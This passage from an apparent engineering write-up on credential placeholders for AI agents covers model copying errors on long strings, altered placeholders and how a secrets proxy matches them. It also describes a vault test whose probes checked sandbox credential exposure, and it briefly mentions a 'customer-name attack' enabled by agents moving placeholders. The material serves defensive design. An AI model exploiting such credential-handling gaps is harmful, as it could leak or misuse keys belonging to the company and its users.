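This advice applies to the payments company's two GitHub tokens, because a model can choose between `GITHUB_READ_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_ISSUES_TOKEN` more easily than between two random handles. But descriptive environment variable names can help in the same way, so the placeholders themselves don't have to be readable.

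The wording of a placeholder can also mislead the model. If the Slack token's placeholder starts with `xoxb-placeholder-`, a model might take the word "placeholder" to mean that the company forgot to add the token. Docker's `proxy-managed` suggests that a proxy will replace the value. The company could also explain the substitution in the agent's instructions. None of these studies tested either approach.

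### Copying long strings

Sealed secrets are the longest placeholders, so accurate copying matters most for them. The sealed Stripe key in the earlier example has 332 characters, compared with 40 for a surrogate of a classic GitHub token. If every character is equally likely to be miscopied, the model will make a mistake in the sealed key about eight times as often as in the surrogate.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters exactly. They ran 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly, but often failed on long runs of one letter. Some copies were too long and others too short. Qwen3.5 sometimes returned nothing, though never for a random string.

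This is likely because models copy partly by matching context. After writing `7f3a9c`, a model can find the same characters earlier in the text and write whatever came next. In a random string, a short sequence rarely appears twice, so the model finds the right place. In a long row of zeros, every position looks alike, so the model can write too many or too few.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found the same weakness in strings with repeated patterns. They built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained. A small model that the researchers trained themselves showed signs of combining context matching with tracking its position in the string.

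These results are fairly encouraging for sealed secrets, because encrypted text looks random, but less so for surrogates filled with zeros. Guo and colleagues give examples of models failing to copy 300-letter runs. Varlock's example is much shorter, so a model may well copy it correctly, but a longer surrogate made of one repeated character would be riskier.

Another test gave worse results for random strings. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), three leading models copied random sequences exactly 81.2%, 78.4% and 99.2% of the time. Differences in the strings, prompts or models could explain the disagreement with Guo and colleagues. Even the best of these rates would be a nuisance for an agent that often had to copy a sealed secret. At 99.2% per copy, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 independent copies is

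$$1 - 0.992^{20} \approx 15\%.$$

These tests also differ from an agent's normal work. Guo and colleagues asked only for the string, whereas an agent might copy a sealed secret while also writing a program. Sealed secrets contain capitals, digits and symbols as well as lower-case letters. But newer models may copy more accurately than those tested.

timflyio's arrangement avoids the problem, because the agent sees only the word `dummy`.

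### Altered placeholders

Models can also change the punctuation around a placeholder. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) replaced personal data with placeholders, asked models to write summaries and reply letters, and then restored the original values. An early version of the program failed when a model dropped a bracket, so Beskorovainyi changed it to accept such variations.

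In the final English test, two small local models wrote 760 answers, and the program restored at least 99% of the placeholders. In Russian it restored only 94.6% of the placeholders for names, mainly because the program itself produced wrong surname endings. Short placeholders therefore survived ordinary writing well once the program accepted damaged brackets. Placeholders made only of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores avoid this damage because they have no brackets.

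A proxy for secrets should be more cautious than Jathanna's program about accepting variations of a placeholder, because an approximate match could attach the wrong Stripe key. Jathanna's program uses approximate matching as a last resort, which is reasonable for restoring a person's name in a letter. *PromptGraph* (2026), another system for hiding private text from a model's provider, restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the table and it passes further checks. It leaves altered or invented placeholders unresolved.

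The effect of a small copying mistake depends on the type of placeholder:

| Placeholder | Likely result of a small mistake |
|---|---|
| Named reference | Usually an unknown name, but if the model drops `_2` from `STRIPE_API_KEY_2`, the proxy uses the other account's key |
| Random handle | No match in the table; if the prefix is intact, the proxy can recognise a damaged placeholder and refuse the request |
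| Key-shaped surrogate | No match in the table; the proxy may take it for an ordinary key and forward it to the service, which rejects it |
| Sealed secret | The integrity tag doesn't match, so the proxy can't open it |
| Dummy value | No effect if the proxy overwrites the header |

Named references are easy to copy, but a mistake can produce another valid name. This is practically impossible with long random handles.

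The software that runs a model's commands can damage a placeholder that the model copied correctly. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real Claude Code sessions. The tool that runs the commands altered 12% of those containing code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message in 80.7% of cases. Someone reading only the transcripts would have blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, but the software between the model and the shell caused more than half. An engineer who finds a damaged placeholder can check whether the model was at fault by comparing the command it wrote with the request that reached the proxy.

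### Requests without a placeholder

The company can also avoid copying mistakes by leaving the placeholder out of the request, as in the Corvic AI vault that Kenney and colleagues tested. The model only has to name a connector, so it never interprets or copies anything that resembles a key.

The researchers decided what each of their 16 probes should find before running them on 27 September 2026. The GitHub call had to succeed, which ruled out a sandbox that looked secure only because it had no network access. A call to OpenAI, for which the sandbox had no connector, had to fail for lack of a credential. The probes also tried two addresses where programs on cloud servers can often get credentials, and both requests timed out.

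Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether each connector worked, so all 16 probes met expectations even though the economic data connector failed. It failed because the service required the key in the web address instead of a header. The service's error message included the name of the missing variable, `api_key`.

With a placeholder, the agent could have read the error, moved the string into the `api_key` parameter and tried again. This would have worked if the proxy replaced placeholders in web addresses. In Corvic's design, the agent had no string to move, so somebody had to correct the connector's settings. However, an agent's ability to move placeholders also makes the customer-name attack possible.

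The experiments tested the vault but not the model's judgement, because each sandbox had only one connector and the model couldn't choose the wrong one. The experiments also don't show how a model behaves when it looks for a key and finds none. It might wrongly conclude that it has no access, just as it might with a label that looks like a missing value. Instructions like those that Fly.io installs in Sprites for its gateway could prevent this mistake.
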